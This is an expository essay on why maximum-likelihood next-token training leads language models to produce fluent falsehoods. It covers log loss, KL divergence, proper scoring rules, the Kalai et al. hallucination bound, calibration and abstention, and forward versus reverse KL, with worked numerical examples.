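# Maximum-likelihood next-token training as a source of fluent falsehood

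## What does next-token training optimise?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on very large language models, which can translate, summarise, write code and answer questions. They also make false statements as fluently as true ones, a failing usually called hallucination. Developers begin building such a model by training it to predict what comes next in an enormous body of human writing. To judge whether this training is itself a source of the falsehoods, we first need to know exactly what quantity it reduces.

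### Tokens and their probabilities

A model reads and predicts text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, describe how developers usually build the vocabulary, which is the list of possible tokens. Developers start with every single character as a token, find the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, add that pair to the list as a new token, and repeat until the list reaches a chosen length. Common words become single tokens, while an unusual surname is split into several. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary size at between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens.

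With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are roughly 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens, so no program could store a probability for each. The way round this is the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a text into a product of next-token probabilities. For a text of three tokens:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

The bar means "given", so the last factor is the probability of the third token given the two before it. At each position, the network computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one. To generate text, the program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and computes the probabilities for the next token.

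Any distribution over texts, even one confined to true texts, can be written exactly as a series of next-token probabilities. Working one token at a time therefore does not by itself explain hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and they trace the errors instead to fitting a model to the distribution of language.

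This fitting is called pretraining. It needs no human labels, because the correct prediction at each position in a text is the token the author wrote next. Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through further stages, together called post-training, often with fewer hallucinations as one of the aims. One common method raises the probability of responses that human raters prefer and penalises moving far from the model's earlier behaviour. Aboulalaâ shows that the ideal result of this method is the earlier distribution with its probabilities reweighted by the ratings, so the probabilities learned in pretraining still matter afterwards.

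### Log loss

Suppose a training text contains the words "She was born in Leeds", and that each word is one token. After "She was", the model gives the next three tokens these probabilities:

| Token the author wrote | Probability the model gave it | Minus the natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| born | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| in | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| Leeds | 0.02 | 3.912 |

The log loss, also called cross-entropy, is the average of the right-hand column, which is 4.828 divided by 3, or 1.609 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A token adds nothing to the loss if the model assigned it a probability of 1, and adds a great deal if that probability was close to zero. Here the name of the town accounts for about four fifths of the total.

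The loss on "Leeds" depends only on the 0.02 probability the model gave it. The loss would be the same whether the remaining 0.98 went to other Yorkshire towns or to the word "bicycle". It would also be the same if the author had made a mistake and the woman was born in Hull.

The product of the three probabilities is 0.008, which is the probability the model gave to the whole phrase. The negative logarithm of 0.008 is 4.828, the sum in the table. Minimising the loss is therefore the same as maximising the probability of the training text, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe it as the most popular way of estimating a probability distribution. Training a language model this way means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters. For each small batch of text, the training program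 works out which tiny change to each parameter would lower the loss on that batch, then makes those changes.

Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss, instead of the loss itself. In this case it is e^1.609, which is 5. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among five equally likely tokens. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, for a model that gave every actual token a probability of 1.

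### What a measured loss contains

No model can reach a perplexity of 1 on fresh human writing, because people do not write predictably. The log loss splits into a part that reflects this and a part that reflects the model. Write p(x) for the probability that a text x really has in human writing and q(x) for the probability the model gives it. For any x,

−log q(x) = −log p(x) + log (p(x) / q(x))

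Averaging both sides over texts drawn from p gives the identity on which much of the theory rests:

expected log loss = entropy of the data + KL(data‖model)

The entropy is the loss a predictor would still have if it knew the exact frequencies of human text. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra loss that arises because the model's probabilities differ from those frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's distribution matches the data's. It is also not symmetric, and this version, the forward KL, weights each mismatch by how often the text occurs in the data.

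Suppose that after the words "Cracking your knuckles is", 70% of writers put "harmful" and 30% put "harmless". The entropy of that choice is 0.61 nats. A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.76 nats, of which 0.61 is the entropy and 0.15 is the model's own error. A model that gives them 0.7 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.61 and no error, in the sense that nothing could predict these writers better. On the next line of a multiplication table, a loss of 0.61 would be entirely model error, because the correct continuation is fully predictable.

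So a loss figure alone is weak evidence of how good a model is. Weather forecasters met this problem long ago. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that scores from different places or seasons confound the forecaster's skill with how predictable the weather was. The problem is worse for text because nobody knows the exact entropy of human writing, so we can't simply subtract it from the loss to get the KL part. Comparing two models on the same text is safer because the entropy is the same for both, so the difference in expected loss is a difference in KL.

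Training uses a finite corpus rather than the full distribution p, so it minimises the divergence from the corpus. A table that stored the corpus and gave every other text a probability of zero would achieve this perfectly, but it would be useless for writing anything new. If the corpus held no errors, the table would also never state a falsehood. Developers want a model that extends to unseen text, and they check this by measuring the loss on text held back from training. Aboulalaâ stresses that closeness to the corpus comes from the training criterion, whereas closeness to the language at large is a separate question of generalisation.

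### Why the best prediction is the true frequency

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if a forecaster can do no better, on average, than to report the probabilities she believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse on average. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the idea to meteorology, where Brier in 1950 was the first to look for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by misreporting their beliefs.

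Plausible scoring formulas can fail the test. One such formula sets a forecaster's score equal to the probability she gave to whatever happened. In the knuckle example, reporting 0.7 and 0.3 gives an average score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while reporting 1 and 0 gives 0.70, so she scores higher by exaggerating. Gneiting and Raftery discuss this linear score as an intuitively appealing but improper rule.

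Log loss passes this test, as the identity above proves. The entropy does not depend on the model, and the KL divergence is zero only when q = p, so the expected loss is lowest only at the true distribution of the text. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument for language models at the level of both tokens and whole texts, since a model that gets every next-token distribution right also gets the probability of every whole text right.

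Other strictly proper rules exist, but log loss is the only one, up to rescaling, that is also local, meaning that it uses just the probability of the outcome that occurred. Brier's score involves the squared probabilities of all the outcomes, which is infeasible to compute for 10^470 texts. Shao and colleagues avoided this problem by applying Brier's score and one other rule token by token. They found that replacing log loss this way could noticeably improve translations and summaries, including those of Meta's LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, where they used the new rules only for fine-tuning. Strictly proper rules can rank imperfect models differently, but the perfect model scores best under all of them, so exchanging one for another doesn't change the target of training.

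Much of this literature uses the word "honest", which is easy to misread. A strictly proper rule elicits an honest forecast of the outcome being scored, which here is the next token. In the knuckles example, a model that put 0.9 on "harmless", the answer that medical evidence supports, would have a higher expected loss (1.64 nats) than one that reproduced the 70–30 split in the text (0.61 nats). Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often things come true, has the same limit. Aboulalaâ notes that a base model's probabilities are calibrated to the event "this token comes next", and that a model can be perfectly calibrated in this sense while giving a false statement a high probability.

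### Probable, believed and true

A sentence can be probable as text, believed by most writers, or true. These properties often occur together, which is why language models are useful at all, but none guarantees another. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, and it answered with the Three Laws of Robotics. Those laws appear throughout science fiction, but few of the people who wrote about them thought that real machines obeyed them. Nearly everyone believes, correctly, that elbows are halfway down the arm, but hardly anyone has had a reason to write it. A private citizen's birthday is a fact, but most writers have no belief about it, and it may appear in one document or none.

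Log loss measures only how well a model predicts what people write. Aboulalaâ writes that high probability "means typical, not correct". Belief affects the loss only by influencing what people write, and truth only by influencing what they believe or write.

Two sorts of false statement follow from this. One is fabrication, a fluent, specific falsehood that no training text contains. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it 2002. DeepSeek's model and Meta's Llama each gave a different title, university and year. All three titles and years were wrong. Nobody outside the companies can search the training data to confirm that the titles are absent, but three conflicting answers look much more like invention than copying.

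An imitative falsehood is a false statement that a model makes because people often write it. Lin and colleagues use the term for false answers with a high likelihood on the training distribution. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis. They contrast such answers with plain failures of learning, such as when GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is 152,643. A better fit to the data should remove the arithmetic mistake, because no body of text makes 14812 the likely continuation, but it won't remove the knuckle myth if the myth is common in the data.

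Fabrication comes mostly from the gap between the model and the data, because a model with a KL of zero would state a false birthday or an invented title only as often as people do. Imitative falsehoods come from the gap between the data and the world, so they would remain even at a KL of zero. Kalai and colleagues grant that a model that exactly matched an error-free training distribution would make no errors, but they say this would take a prohibitive amount of data. They argue that well-trained base models should be expected to err even when trained only on correct data.

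Yet base models do get many facts right. Serrano and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the signing of the Declaration of Independence that breaks off at "in the year". Both "1501" and "1776" would be fluent, and a model that has learned only grammar and style cannot choose between them. Beyond a certain point, a model can lower its loss further only by learning something about the subject of the text. It comes to favour "1776" because people wrote "1776", and they wrote it because it was true. No term of the loss refers to the world, so whatever truthfulness a base model has must have come indirectly, in some way like this. It remains to explain how much truthfulness a model can gain this way, and at which points in training it is lost.

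## Why does the loss reward a guess over "I don't know"?

Suppose a training text contains the sentence "Edith Marlow's birthday is 7 March", and nothing else in the corpus mentions her. When training reaches the date, the model has no information about her birthday. If each possible answer is a single token, the model can do no better than spread its probability evenly over the 365 dates. This gives the date in the text a probability of 1/365 and a loss of ln 365, or 5.90 nats.

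Now suppose the model put 90% of its probability on "I don't know" and spread the other 10% evenly over the dates. The true date would have a probability of 1/3,650, and the loss would be 8.20 nats. That is 2.30 nats more than if the model had spread all its probability over the dates, even though it has no information about which date is right in either case. Training therefore adjusts the model's parameters until most of the probability on "I don't know" has moved to the dates.

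Caution pays only where the text itself says "I don't know". Let a be the fraction of writers who do so at this point, and r the probability the model gives to those words. The expected loss is

−a ln r − (1 − a) ln((1 − r)/365)

and it is lowest at r = a. The model therefore learns to abstain as often as writers do, not as often as it is itself ignorant. A probability of 90% would be right only if nine writers in ten broke off at this point to admit they had no idea.

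Hardly any training texts start to state a birthday and then admit ignorance, because people who don't know a birthday don't begin a sentence that states it. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, remark that a model is unlikely to continue a sentence it can't finish correctly with "actually never mind, I have no idea", since training texts lack such retractions. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, note that language models often give "I don't know" a high probability as an answer to a question, presumably because people often reply that way. This helps when the writers and the model are ignorant of the same things, as with questions nobody can answer, but not with an obituary, whose writer knew the date.

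### From a forecast to a claim

An even spread of probability over 365 dates is an honest forecast when the birthday is unknown, but a chatbot shows the user words instead of probabilities. It draws one date from that spread and writes "Her birthday is 12 August", which is false 364 times in 365 and looks just like a sentence backed by good evidence.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. We would expect the answers to vary like this if the model were sampling from a distribution spread over many dates, but a user who saw only one answer could not have told from it that the model was guessing.

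A program can guess a date even if it always picks the most likely option instead of drawing at random. Suppose one writer in a hundred abstains, so that "I don't know" has a probability of 1% and each date has 0.27%. "I don't know" is then the most likely single answer, and a program that compared whole answers and picked the most likely one would abstain. But programs usually pick one token at a time. If the date begins with the month, "March" has the combined probability of 31 dates, about 8.4%, compared with 1% for the "I" of "I don't know", so the program starts with a month and then has to choose a day.

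Kalai and Vempala trace the reward for guessing to two different uses of the same probabilities. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone keyboard that offers "sandwich" and "salad" after "tuna" is useful because the person typing knows what the woman ate and picks the right word. If a program uses the same probabilities to write the whole sentence, no one who knows the facts chooses the words, and nearly every such sentence will be untrue. Pretraining optimises the model to predict the next word, as the keyboard does.

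### One claim, many wordings

The loss is also computed on strings of words, while truth is a property of claims, and one claim can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model puts 30% of its probability on abstaining, split evenly among ten phrases such as "I'm not sure" and "no idea", and 5% on one particular date. Abstaining is six times as probable as that date, but the date is the most likely single string because each abstaining phrase gets only 3%.

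Holtzman and colleagues called this surface form competition and found it in multiple-choice tests. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "whirlpool bath", "puddle", "cup" and "coffee cup". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is correct but not listed, and give "whirlpool bath" less than "puddle". When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada", but it ranked "Canada" higher when the correct option was written as "U.S. of A."

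Their remedy was to divide each option's probability by the probability it has after a generic phrase such as "the answer is", which corrects for some wordings being rarer than others. With no retraining, this raised the largest GPT-3's score on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. On the easier half of ARC, another science test, the same correction lowered its score from 73.5% to 63.3%, so competing wordings can't account for every wrong choice. A follow-up, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), shows that they account for none when the strings outside the list hold less probability than the gap between the top two options, because adding the missing wordings back then cannot change which option wins.

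A model could assign excellent probabilities to tokens and still produce text with little factual information, which matters for any theory of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala give the example of old trigram models, which predicted each word from the two before it. These models had well-calibrated token probabilities but mostly produced gibberish. Kalai and Vempala therefore defined calibration over the pieces of information in a text instead of over its tokens.

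### Generating and judging

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, formalises the birthday case as a theorem. It starts from the idea that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them, since a model that generates text must in effect accept or reject every candidate.

Take a finite set of plausible strings and divide it into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. Write |V| and |E| for how many there are of each. The Is-It-Valid test draws half its strings from the training distribution, which contains only valid ones, and the other half evenly from the errors. Any language model can sit this test if we read its probabilities as verdicts, with "valid" for every string whose probability is above 1/|E| and "error" for the rest. Let err_iiv be the fraction of these verdicts that are wrong, and err the probability that the model generates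 an error when it writes freely. Then

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

As before, let p be the distribution of the training text and q the model's distribution. Let A be the set of strings whose probability under q is above the threshold. Then δ = |q(A) − p(A)| is the gap between how often the model produces strings from A and how often they occur in the data. It measures miscalibration at a single threshold.

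The proof is short. Since the test is half valid strings and half errors, twice err_iiv equals the share of errors judged valid plus the share of valid text judged invalid. Each error judged valid has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates such errors at least as often as the first share. The second share is p's probability outside A, and the model's own probability outside A is at least the second share minus δ. Each valid string outside A has a model probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid strings account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability there. The rest must fall on errors.

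Edith Marlow's birthday illustrates the bound. The 364 wrong dates are errors, while the right date and "I don't know" are both valid answers. Every writer gives the date rather than saying "I don't know".

| Model | Loss on the true date (nats) | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over 365 dates | 5.90 | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| 90% on "I don't know", the rest spread evenly | 8.20 | 0.9 | 9.5% | 10.0% |
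| Always "I don't know" | infinite | 1 | none | 0% |
| Everything on the true date | 0 | 0 | none | 0% |

The first three models all lack the same information. Among them, errors fall only when δ rises, and the loss rises with δ. The last model avoids this trade-off because it has the information.

### Why training removes the miscalibration

The theorem would be harmless if trained models had a large δ. Kalai and colleagues argue that log loss drives it towards zero. Imagine multiplying the model's probability for every string in A by a factor s, then rescaling everything so that the total is one again. The expected loss becomes

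loss(s) = loss(1) + ln(1 − q(A) + s·q(A)) − p(A)·ln s

The slope of the loss at s = 1, where nothing has yet changed, is q(A) − p(A), and its size is δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in s in one direction lowers the loss. For the model that puts 90% on "I don't know", the slope is 0.9, so training would immediately lower that answer's probability.

So a model at a minimum of the loss has a δ of zero, provided that its parameters allow something close to this rescaling, which is a mild condition for a network with billions of parameters. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) gives a similar but more general result, which bounds a predictor's calibration error from above and below in terms of how much simple adjustments to its outputs could still reduce the loss.

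Calibration of this sort is easy to achieve and is no evidence of knowledge, since a model that gave every string the same probability would also have a δ of zero. But this strengthens the theorem, which has to assume very little about how good the model is.

### Which facts does the bound cover?

The bound assumes that the training data contain no errors. Real corpora contain many, and Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher there, so this assumption favors the optimistic case. The bound is more seriously limited by its need for many wrong answers to each right one. On a true-or-false question, |V|/|E| is 1 and the bound is uninformative, although they prove a separate result for multiple choice.

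How large err_iiv is depends on the subject. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so it can tell good spelling from bad and rarely misspells, but no pattern connects a name to a birthday. For such arbitrary facts, the paper estimates the error with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample estimates the total probability of everything missing from the sample. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to state false birthdays at least 20% of the time, less δ and some small corrections. With a billion training examples, those corrections come to about one percentage point.

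This version of the theorem allows some answers in the training data to be "I don't know". Each question has its own rate of abstention, which doesn't depend on the right answer. The bound still holds because these abstentions carry no information about which answers the model has failed to learn.

The result covers fewer hallucinations than its fame suggests. Kalai and Vempala, who proved an earlier version without questions or abstentions, point out that references to books and articles usually appear in many places. They see no statistical reason for a model to invent such references, and suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. By that reasoning, the false dissertation titles in the 2025 paper are not a clear case of its theorem for arbitrary facts, since a published dissertation is probably listed in several places. The general bound still applies to them, but it doesn't explain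 why the model cannot tell a real title from an invented one.

The proof assumes only that someone fitted a distribution to text, so it doesn't depend on the type of network or on word-by-word prediction. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that writing one token at a time may cause further errors when computational limits are taken into account. For example, a model that has already written "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named" cannot continue truthfully, and working out in advance that a sentence will have no true ending may take a lot of computation.

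The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers what it can using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text, and training on log loss would never produce it.

### Replies and tests

Das and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Innovation* that giving up calibration would not stop most models from producing falsehoods. They work in the framework of the 2024 paper and define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. A calibrated model that has missed enough facts must innovate, and any model that innovates will, with high probability, produce falsehoods, regardless of its calibration. More training data does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps innovating. An uncalibrated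 model avoids the problem only if it also stops saying anything new, which makes its output less varied.

The proof assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This seems reasonable to me for strangers' birthdays, but it is wrong for arithmetic, because a calculator produces true sums that no text contains.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the earlier bound in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained word-pair models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They changed how often records repeated to raise the share of facts seen exactly once from 0% to 100%, and the rate of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The false-record rate stayed below the share of facts seen once because miscalibration also grew, which the bound permits.

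Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small, older language models on invented biographies and deliberately made them miscalibrated by repeating a few of the training examples. Showing T5-small 5% of the examples ten times over near the end of training cut false statements by about 40%. The two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, got worse under that treatment and improved by only 8–10% when the repetition came at the start. The results support the direction of the theory, but the remedy is unreliable, and they warn that a model may tend to bring up the repeated facts unasked.

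Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested the calibration premise on a much larger scale in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 experiments, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated. When about 70% of the samples agreed, the shared answer was right about 70% of the time.

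Their explanation extends the slope argument from strings to meanings. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence was 70%, it could lower its loss by shifting probability away from its most probable answers in those cases. Pretraining should correct such an easily fixed error, as long as the model can estimate its likely answer before it starts writing. As this account predicts, calibration broke down on mathematics problems when models reasoned at length before answering.

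A base model's probabilities often contain the information that would justify an "I don't know", but a single sampled answer omits it.

### Guesses after pretraining

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 essay *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* proposes calling these errors guesses. It argues that "hallucination" suggests a deranged mind, whereas a model that names the wrong inventor of the cotton gin is doing what a student does in an exam where a blank and a wrong answer both score zero. "Guess" does fit the birthday case better, but the essay goes too far in claiming that training rewards correct guesses and leaves wrong ones unpunished. A model that put half its probability on one arbitrary date and spread the rest evenly would have an average loss of 6.57 nats, against 5.90 for an even spread over all dates. Log loss therefore punishes overconfidence, though it gives no credit for declining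 to answer.

The exam analogy better fits what happens later. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such marking, a guess with one chance in 365 of being right scores better on average than abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question, with one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points, so a blind guess at a birthday has an expected score of about −9.

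Post-training removes log loss and the pressure it creates towards calibration. The model can then make fewer errors, but only if probability moves from errors to abstentions or to facts it has learned. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models were often miscalibrated, and typically overconfident. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise reports that post-training harms calibration even where accuracy improves, and attributes this to developers optimising what they measure.

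These models still contain signs of uncertainty. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before the first word of each reply, they compared the model's highest score for a token that would begin an answer with its highest score for one that would begin an abstention. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions far better than chance, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones on average (range 11% to 41%).

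Instructions can shift that balance. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, a set of lecture notes by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (March 2026), describes a trial of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. When told that abstaining would earn partial credit, all four models abstained more often. The experimenters also ran each model twice and replaced its answer with "I don't know" whenever the two runs disagreed. This reduced false answers but also discarded some correct ones. The cautious versions scored higher when the prompt included credit for abstaining, and lower when it did not.

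## Does maximum likelihood spread probability onto fabrications?

A model that has not learned Edith Marlow's birthday spreads its probability over 365 dates, and 364 of them are wrong. Training with log loss produces this spread because it minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(data‖model). Minimising the reverse KL, KL(model‖data), can instead lead the same model to concentrate on a few things it gets right. Several writers, including Aboulalaâ, partly attribute hallucination to the direction of the divergence. They are partly right, but the effect depends on whether the model can fit the data and on who chooses the subject it writes about.

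### The two directions, term by term

With p for the data and q for the model, as before, the two divergences are

forward KL = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

reverse KL = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x))

Each sum has one term for every possible text. If a true sentence has a probability of 0.01 in the data but the model gives it only 0.0001, its term in the forward KL is 0.01 × ln 100, or 0.046 nats. This term grows without limit as the model's probability approaches zero. In the reverse KL, the same sentence contributes only about −0.0005 nats. Leaving out a true sentence therefore has little direct effect on the reverse KL but can greatly increase the forward KL.

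If a false sentence never occurs in the data, its term in the forward KL is zero, however much probability the model gives it. Its term in the reverse KL is infinite if the model gives it any probability.

The forward KL limits false sentences indirectly. Probabilities add up to one, so any probability the model gives to a false sentence is missing from the true ones, which increases their terms in the divergence. But, as with the loss on a single token, the divergence is the same wherever the missing probability went.

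For these reasons statisticians call the forward KL mass-covering and the reverse KL mode-seeking (a mode is a peak of a distribution). The usual illustration, which appears in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) among other places, fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. If the peaks are at −3 and 3, each with half the data and a standard deviation of 0.5, the forward KL is lowest when the curve has the same mean and variance as the data, which puts its peak at 0. The curve then has 38% of its probability between −1.5 and 1.5, compared with about 0.1% of the data. The reverse KL is lowest when the curve fits one peak and misses the other.

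### Anna and Ben

Suppose the data contain two true strings, "Anna–Paris" and "Ben–Rome", each with probability 1/2. The model has to choose the name and city independently. It can learn how often each name and city occurs, but not which city goes with which name.

Let a be the model's probability for Anna and b its probability for Paris. Then

forward KL = −ln 2 − ½ ln(a(1 − a)) − ½ ln(b(1 − b))

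This is lowest at a = b = 1/2, so the model gives 1/4 to each of the four pairs, and half its output is fabricated. The reverse KL is infinite unless both false pairs have zero probability. Only two models of this kind meet that condition, one that always writes "Anna–Paris" and one that always writes "Ben–Rome".

Total variation distance, half the summed absolute difference between the two distributions, falls between these extremes. It equals one minus the distributions' overlap, Σ min(p(x), q(x)). The best model gives Anna and Paris the same probability t. As t rises from 1/2, the overlap is t² + (1 − t)², which grows until t² reaches 1/2. Beyond that point, "Anna–Paris" adds no more overlap, and raising t only takes probability from "Ben–Rome". The overlap is therefore largest at t = √½, about 0.707 (or, by symmetry, 0.293).

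| What training minimises | Anna–Paris | Ben–Rome | Anna–Rome | Ben–Paris | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Total variation | 50% | 8.6% | 20.7% | 20.7% | 41.4% |
| Reverse KL | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the model could link names to cities, it would match the data exactly and fabricate nothing under any of the three, because each is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Real language models can link a name to a city, so the restriction represents a link that a model has failed to learn because it has too few parameters or has seen too few examples.

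Zucchet and Linderman (2026) tested this in a small simulation in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*. They trained a single layer of weights to reproduce next-token distributions over a vocabulary of 64, and varied the number of contexts it had to handle. With few contexts, the layer could fit them all, and training on forward or reverse KL gave almost the same result. With more contexts than the layer could fit, training on forward KL always produced predictions that were more spread out than the target distributions.

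They also prove that once training on the forward KL has settled, the model's average entropy equals the data's entropy plus the remaining KL. In the Anna–Ben example, the data's entropy and the remaining KL are each ln 2, so the model's entropy is ln 4. Zucchet and Linderman report that the relation also holds quantitatively in language model pretraining, where a model's average entropy equals its training loss. Because the relation describes averages, it guarantees nothing about any single token or training step, as *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The extra entropy also doesn't have to fall on falsehoods, since a model can be unsure between two synonyms.

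Researchers sometimes mix the two directions. Kim and Baek (2026), in *Explain in Your Own Words*, use the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with a blend of the two:

β KL(p‖m) + (1 − β) KL(q‖m), where m = βp + (1 − β)q

Training on it behaves like training on the forward KL when β is near 0 and the reverse KL when β is near 1. In the Anna–Ben example, fabrication drops abruptly between these extremes. At β = 1/2, the even spread over four pairs and the single true pair both score 0.216 nats, and the compromises between them score worse. Just below 1/2, half of the best model's output is fabricated, and just above 1/2, none is. Zucchet and Linderman found a similar jump in the entropy of their simulated models once training had converged, though the change was gradual early in training.

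### Which mode survives?

The two true strings were equally common, so the reverse KL was the same whichever one the model reproduced. *CoDMD* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on video generation, gives the general rule. If the data consist of several separate parts and the model can reproduce only one of them, the reverse KL is minus the logarithm of that part's share of the data. It is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the largest part, and there is no further penalty for dropping the others.

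The most common answer in the data may be a popular error. In the knuckle-cracking example, 70% of writers put "harmful". A model that could reproduce only one of the two answers would have a reverse KL of 0.36 nats if it always wrote "harmful" and 1.20 nats if it always wrote "harmless". Minimizing reverse KL would therefore make the model repeat in every answer a myth that appears in 70% of the text. Reverse KL helps only against fabrications, which the data do not contain.

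### When the user chooses the name

The model in the last row of the table fabricates nothing because it generates its own subjects. With a chatbot, the user usually supplies the subject. If someone asks this model where Ben lives, it answers "Paris" every time, because the city it generates doesn't depend on the name.

Suppose instead that training covers both questions equally often, and the model still can't link the city to the name. It must then use the same distribution over answers for both questions. The best choice under the forward KL is the ordinary average of the two correct distributions, while the best under the reverse KL is their geometric mean (the square root of the product for each answer, rescaled to add up to one). The geometric mean exists only if the wrong city has some probability in the data, so suppose one writer in ten thousand names it and the rest are right. Both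 averages then give Paris and Rome 50% each, so half the answers are false under either divergence. This agrees with Zucchet and Linderman's simulation, where the reverse KL usually made the model's distribution less spread out than its target, but made it more spread out when there were too many contexts to tell apart.

The two directions differ again if "I don't know" is a possible answer. Suppose 5% of writers give that answer to either question, and one in ten thousand names the wrong city. The ordinary average leaves "I don't know" at 5% and gives each city 47.5%. The geometric mean gives each city √(0.9499 × 0.0001), or 0.0097, and gives "I don't know" 0.05. After rescaling, the model abstains 72% of the time and names the wrong city 14% of the time.

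The reverse KL favors answers that are never very improbable under the data distribution, and "I don't know" is such an answer. Minimizing the forward KL, as log loss does, only trains a model to abstain as often as writers do. Training on the reverse KL could therefore add some of the caution that log loss doesn't reward, provided that the data contain some abstentions and that false answers are much rarer than abstentions.

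### How many errors can the forward KL allow?

Although the forward KL has no term for falsehoods, a low value does limit them. Assume that the data contain no errors, and let ε be the fraction of the model's output that is false. The model has 1 − ε left for all the true strings together. The cheapest way to divide it is in the data's own proportions, for the same reason that the true frequencies are the best forecast under log loss. Each true string then has a model probability of (1 − ε)p(x), every log ratio in the sum equals −ln(1 − ε), and so does the KL. Any other division makes the KL larger. Therefore

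KL ≥ −ln(1 − ε), or equivalently ε ≤ 1 − e^(−KL)

In the Anna–Ben example, the forward KL is ln 2, so the limit is 1/2, which is exactly the share the model fabricates. The limit is also exact for Edith Marlow's birthday. An even spread over 365 dates has a KL of ln 365, so the limit is 99.7%, which is the actual error rate.

The limit is nearly useless for a long text. Aboulalaâ shows that the KL of a whole text is the sum of the KLs of its next-token predictions, averaged over contexts from the data. An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token therefore adds up to 0.2 nats over a sentence of 20 tokens, which allows an error in up to 18% of sentences. Over 1,000 tokens it adds up to 10 nats, and the limit rises to 1 − e^(−10), so up to 99.995% of texts could contain an error.

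Whether maximum likelihood spreads probability onto fabrications depends on where the model's excess loss arises. A model that writes "automobile" less often than people do has a higher loss as a result, but it hasn't stated anything false. Nobody can calculate the limit that excess loss sets on fabrication for a real model, because that would require knowing the entropy of human writing.

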